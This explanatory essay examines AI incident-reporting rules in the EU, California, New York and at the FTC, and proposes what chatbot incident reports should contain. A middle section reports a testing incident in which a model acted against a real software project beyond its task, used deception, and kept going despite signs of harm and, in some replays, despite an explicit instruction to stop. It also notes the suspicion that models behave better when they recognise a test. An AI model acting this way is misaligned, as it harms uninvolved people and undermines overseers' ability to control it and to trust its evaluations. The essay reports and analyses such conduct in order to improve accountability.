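The EU AI Act's best-known reporting duty, in Article 73, applies only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not on the list, so its developer does not have to report incidents under Article 73. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

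Article 73 has a weakness that other lawmakers should avoid copying. The developer must report once it has established that the AI system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A developer that has persuaded itself that the user was the only cause could therefore conclude that it has nothing to report. The article does protect evidence well. Before telling the authorities, the developer may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

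The Act has a separate rule for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident, even if the AI led to it only indirectly. The rule has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since August 2026.

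The Act specifies little about what these reports must contain, but a voluntary code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Under the code, the company in this example would send a first report within 15 days, or 10 if the user had died, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. It would have to describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed.

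This is the best of the current rules on causes, because a company that blames the user must also discuss its safeguards. But the code doesn't specifically require the company to explain who approved the release or what warnings they had. The reports are also confidential, so other developers may learn nothing from them. If a small firm had rented the model for its own companion app, the family would probably complain to that firm, and the model's developer might never hear about it.

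California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. These include catastrophic harm, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The law is about much rarer dangers than the chatbot's behaviour, although a lawyer might stretch "loss of control" to cover it. A report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, which could be as brief as "The user bypassed our safeguards."

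New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53 but shortens the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. A fast report is useful in an emergency, but the company will rarely know the cause of the incident that soon.

SB 243 was written for cases like this one. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes bots used only for customer service. The operator must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, it must also tell the state each year how many referrals it made and what procedures it uses.

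The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Depending on how a company counts referrals, a single user in Adam Raine's position could add dozens to its total and make a failing safeguard look effective. A low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the software missed those who were. SB 243 also lets injured people sue over violations, which may make companies more careful, but it doesn't require them to explain what went wrong.

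### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A regulator can also demand a company's records instead of waiting for its explanation. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on October 14, 2026. The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency also planned to question executives. The FTC confirmed that it was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

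The incidents behind the subpoenas mostly involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, but marketing and safeguards matter just as much for a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for vulnerable people while its own tests showed otherwise, the ads and test results together would be strong evidence. By June, several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

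Old documents are valuable because staff wrote them before anyone had to defend the product, but employees who expect subpoenas may write less down. The public may also wait a long time for the results. When the FTC began a separate study of chatbots and children in 2025, Claims Journal (2025) noted that the agency's reports on such studies can take years.

The US government has also told AI companies to notify it immediately of incidents and fix them. Curi reports that this order came from a new federal task force on superintelligence, whose co-chair, Andrew Ferguson, also runs the FTC. A company would therefore be reporting its incidents to a body co-chaired by the head of an agency that may sue it. Pilots objected to a similar arrangement in 1975, and the solution was to send the reports to NASA instead.

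### Two accounts of the same failure

On October 23, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Anthropic published separate accounts of an incident in July. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had acted against a real software project unrelated to the test. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 was working as an agent, not chatting with a customer, but the two organisations still had to decide how much to blame the model and how much to blame the test conditions.

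In its *Incident Report* (2026), published a week after it discovered the problem, AISI blamed both the model and itself. The model had pursued its task too persistently. AISI had left the internet open, switched off the usual safety filters and not told the model to avoid this kind of behaviour. Some of its instructions had also wrongly implied that the task was impossible within the rules. AISI had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Google and OpenAI only partly traced their incidents to their own decisions in this way.

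Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), focused more on the test, saying the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely. By October the emphasis had changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) still mentioned the open internet and the missing safeguards, but it examined what the behaviour revealed about the model. Anthropic called that behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

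*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's October report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on the model and left the security of the test to other publications. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the harmful action. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person it was targeting was real and uninvolved. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued every time. When they then added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

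Those results are evidence for both sets of causes. A model that ignores 16 clear signs that it is about to harm a real person has a serious problem, whoever designed the test. But the explicit instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, so it probably mattered that AISI gave no such instruction in July. The test is imperfect because it put the new instruction in the summary, whereas a real tester would normally put it in the original prompt.

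The two accounts differ more over whether the problem is going away. Newer Claude models behaved much better, and Anthropic suggests improved training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI replies that those models may have behaved well because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even when this required bad reasoning. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

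Both organisations were fairly critical of themselves. This may have been easy because nobody had suffered serious harm, but it probably also helped that they shared transcripts and findings, so either could have contradicted a self-serving account by the other. A company that explains its own chatbot's failure rarely risks being contradicted, because it is usually the only one with the full records.

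AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so neither was an independent investigator. AISI is therefore giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact an METR review of its risk report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change, but no airline has that power over the NTSB. For METR's investigation of some related incidents, Anthropic agreed to give it much wider access, including to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

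### What should a report contain?

A good reporting rule for chatbots would make harm the trigger for a report, as aviation's does. A company would have to report whenever it learned that someone had died or been badly hurt after its chatbot discussed self-harm with them, even if it denied that the chatbot was a cause. It would file the basic facts within days and its analysis a few months later.

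*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs and system documentation and make them available to investigators. Besides what any full postmortem should cover, such as the dates, the approval and the repair, a report on a chatbot could build on those records with these fields:

- The model version, the system prompt, the settings in use and any warnings that the company's own software raised during the conversation.
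- A separate finding on the user's behaviour, the model, the other software, any suppliers and the company's own decisions. The company could write "not examined", but it could not leave a line blank.
- The results of replaying the conversation with one suspected cause removed at a time.
- The evidence for each finding, and whether the company considers it established or only likely.

The second field would make blaming the user less useful. In the self-harm case, the company could still report that the user disguised some messages. But it would also have to say whether it had examined the decisions it made before launch, and if it answered "not examined", a regulator could ask why.

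Replaying the conversation would show how much the user's disguise contributed to the harmful reply. In an invented example, the company runs each version of the conversation 200 times. The original produces 60 harmful replies, and rewriting the user's messages to remove the disguise reduces that to 50. Keeping the disguise but making the chatbot stop and offer a human counsellor after the second warning sign reduces it to 4. The disguise therefore raised the rate from 25% to 30%, while the interruption would prevent nearly all of the harmful replies. A company could truthfully blame the user for getting around its safeguards without disclosing these results.

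The report should also state the number of trials. If 1,000 plain versions of a question produce no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Among the estimated 1.2 million people a week whose ChatGPT conversations show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that rate would affect about 3,600 people a week.

Companies could not write such detailed reports about every worrying conversation at that scale. They could submit them for known deaths and serious injuries, and publish failure rates from random samples of the rest. Small firms would need help from the developer whose model they rent, so the rule should require the developer to provide it.

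### Letting outsiders report flaws

Outsiders often find a problem before anyone gets hurt. In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a weakness can usually report it privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a similar system for AI, with standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass each report to other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

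Colin Fraser could have used a standard reporting system in 2024, when outsiders had no agreed way to settle his dispute with Microsoft over Copilot. His report would have contained his exact prompt and the number of times he tried it. Microsoft would have had to record whether it could reproduce the reply, and other developers could have tried the same prompt on their own models.

A dated report from an outsider makes it harder for a company to call the next incident unforeseeable. That helps victims, but it gives companies a reason to discourage such reports. Publishing some flaws could help people who want to misuse a chatbot, so the researcher and the company may need to agree on what to leave out. If the company alone decides, it can leave out details just because they are embarrassing.

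### Objections to fuller reports

Companies will object that a candid report could make them lose a lawsuit. Lawmakers could follow the NTSB's example and keep the company's analysis of causes out of claims for damages, while leaving the logs, emails and test results available to the victim's lawyers. The protection should cover only the analysis, or companies would put every damaging fact there to keep it out of court.

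Barring a company's incident analysis from court would hurt families, who have much less technical knowledge than the company. The analysis may be the clearest explanation of what happened to their relative. Preventing them from using it in court would be hard to justify unless the public can read it and an independent body can check it. If the analysis also stayed secret, the rule would mainly benefit the company.

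The privacy objection is stronger. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and a chat can identify someone even after the company removes the name. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings while letting it publish the relevant parts of the transcript. A regulator could read the full chat under confidentiality rules and publish a short description, with quotations only if the user or the family agrees. Random samples would need more care, because most of the people in them would never know that anyone had reported on their conversations.

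Trade secrets should be easier to protect. An investigator can replay a conversation without having the model's weights, and xAI already publishes some of Grok's prompts. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the complete transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies. Information about training is more sensitive, but the AISI researchers' uncertainty shows how much an investigator may need it. There is much less reason to keep a user's own messages secret, and a rule could guarantee that users, or bereaved parents like Megan Garcia, can see them.

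Lawyers may still write the reports, and they can fill almost any narrative field with accurate sentences that explain nothing, as companies have often done in public statements. Replay results and dated test plans leave less room for this, especially if a regulator can repeat a few of the tests and fine companies for false answers. The law could also require a signature from the engineer who led the investigation. But an engineer who had no say in the launch could then take the blame for it, so the executive who approved the release should have to sign too.
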